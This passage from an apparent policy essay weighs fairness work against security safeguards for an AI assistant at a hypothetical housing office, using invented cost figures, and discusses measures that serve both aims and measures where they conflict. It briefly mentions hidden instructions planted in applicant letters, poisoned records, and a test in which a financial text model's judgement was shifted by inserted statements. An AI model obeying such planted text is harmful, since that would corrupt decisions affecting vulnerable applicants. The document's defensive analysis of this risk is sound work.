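The following numbers are as invented as the housing office itself. Suppose the office can afford either a fairness programme or a security safeguard, at the same price. The programme would prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals a year. An attacker who compromised the assistant would spoil 40,000 decisions, which is 100 working days' output at 400 a day. If $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a compromise, the two prevent equal harm on average when

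$$\Delta p \times 40{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

so $\Delta p$ is 2.5 percentage points. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance from 5% to 2.5% would match the programme.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cut in yearly chance needed to match the programme |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 points |
| Only a quarter of the spoiled decisions are as harmful as a wrongful refusal | 10 points |
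| The office notices the compromise after 10 working days instead of 100 | 25 points |
| Half the attackers whom the safeguard blocks get in another way | 5 points before they adapt |
| The office counts each refusal caused by discrimination as twice as bad | 5 points |
| The safeguard protects ten similar offices that one attack would hit together | 0.25 points |

The last change favours security only if the fairness programme stays local. If the provider corrected the same bias for all ten offices, the programme would prevent 10,000 refusals and the figure would return to 2.5 points.

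Faster detection reduces harm even though it doesn't stop any attacks. If the yearly chance of a compromise is 5%, noticing it after 50 days instead of 100 would prevent 20,000 bad decisions one year in 20. That averages 1,000 a year, as many as the fairness programme prevents.

The largest difficulty is that the office doesn't know the chance of a compromise. If it is below 2.5% a year, even a perfect safeguard would save fewer decisions than the programme. At 20%, a safeguard that removed an eighth of the risk would save as many. Suppose the office considers 1% and 10% equally likely. A safeguard that halves the risk would then save an average of 1,100 decisions a year, slightly more than the programme, but it would save 2,000 if the chance is 10% and only 200 if it is 1%. The choice therefore depends on how much weight the office gives the higher estimate. An attack test would help somewhat,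 though it measures how easily someone could get in, not how many people will try.

Attackers also adapt, so a filter that works this year may do much less next year, which is another reason to limit permissions. By contrast, a scoring rule corrected for bias stays corrected until the data or the applicants change.

An average also doesn't show who is harmed. If the 1,000 wrongful refusals all fall on a group of 5,000 single parents, one in five of them is refused unfairly every year. If a compromise of the system spread its damage over everyone, many people would think it worse to leave the unfair refusals uncorrected, even if the total harm were equal. But an attacker could also target one group, so concentrated harm isn't always a reason to favour fairness work over security. One reason to give a sudden compromise more weight than the average suggests is that the office would have to review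 40,000 decisions at once while the families waited.

The calculation is useful only for deciding how to spend money that remains after the office has met its legal duties on discrimination and security. Under EU and British equality law, saving money is generally not enough to justify discrimination, and data protection law requires appropriate security however much the office spends on fairness.

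### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures serve both security and ethical use, and the office should usually adopt those first. For example, the office needs a record of who made and changed the old decisions so that it can detect tampering. The same record can also reveal that one caseworker refused far more single parents than the others did, before the assistant learns to do the same.

An applicant's lawyer can also use logs kept for investigating attacks to see what the assistant relied on, but only if the logs include the reasons for a decision, which a security team might not think to keep.

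An appeal can correct a wrongful refusal whether bias, a mistake or an attacker caused it. If appeals suddenly start succeeding for applicants from one street, someone should look for a poisoned record.

Limiting the assistant's permissions protects applicants' privacy in normal use as well as during an attack, but it doesn't reduce bias in the files the assistant is allowed to read.

The same test can sometimes find both kinds of fault. In the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the Alan Turing Institute examined FinBERT, a model that judges whether financial text is positive or negative. The researchers found no significant disparity between texts about richer and poorer parts of the world, but they could change the model's judgement by adding a strongly positive statement or some large numbers, which someone could exploit to mislead investors. Testers at the housing office could similarly change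 one detail in a letter at a time, such as a name or a hidden sentence, and compare the drafts.

### Where the aims conflict

Security and ethical use conflict most plainly over how much to disclose. Applicants need to know how the office sets priority if they are to challenge a decision, but an attacker can use the same information to write a more effective letter. The Dutch government kept secret the workings of SyRI, a system that scored people for the risk of benefit fraud, partly so that people couldn't adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in part because people could not check how the system worked.

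The office can avoid most of this conflict by publishing the rules on priority and the assistant's error rates for different groups, while keeping passwords, filter settings and unfixed flaws secret.

Monitoring conflicts with privacy because the office can't look for hidden instructions without scanning letters that describe illnesses and violence at home. Automatic scanning is less intrusive than having staff read the letters. But the office should not start using a system it bought to find attacks to monitor how applicants behave or how fast caseworkers work.

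Fairness also conflicts with privacy, and this creates a security problem. To check for bias, the office may need a table of applicants' ethnicity, health and disabilities, which would be valuable to a thief. The office could store the table separately from the assistant and let only a few auditors use it. Some tests could avoid real data, as Coefficient Systems did by using artificial CVs, but invented letters won't show how the office has treated real applicants.

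Security measures can also exclude people. An identity check protects an applicant from a violent former partner who writes in her name, but a homeless applicant may have no passport or fixed address. The office needs another way to confirm such applicants' identity, such as through a shelter or a social worker.

A filter that checks letters for hidden instructions can be unintentionally unfair. If it wrongly held back 1% of the office's 100,000 letters, it would delay 1,000 applicants a year, as many as the fairness programme saves from a wrongful refusal. A delay is usually less serious than a refusal. But if most of those letters came from people writing in a second language, because the filter flagged their unusual phrasing, the office would have introduced a new form of discrimination. It should therefore test the filter for bias before switching it on, and have a person read every letter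 it holds back within a day or two.
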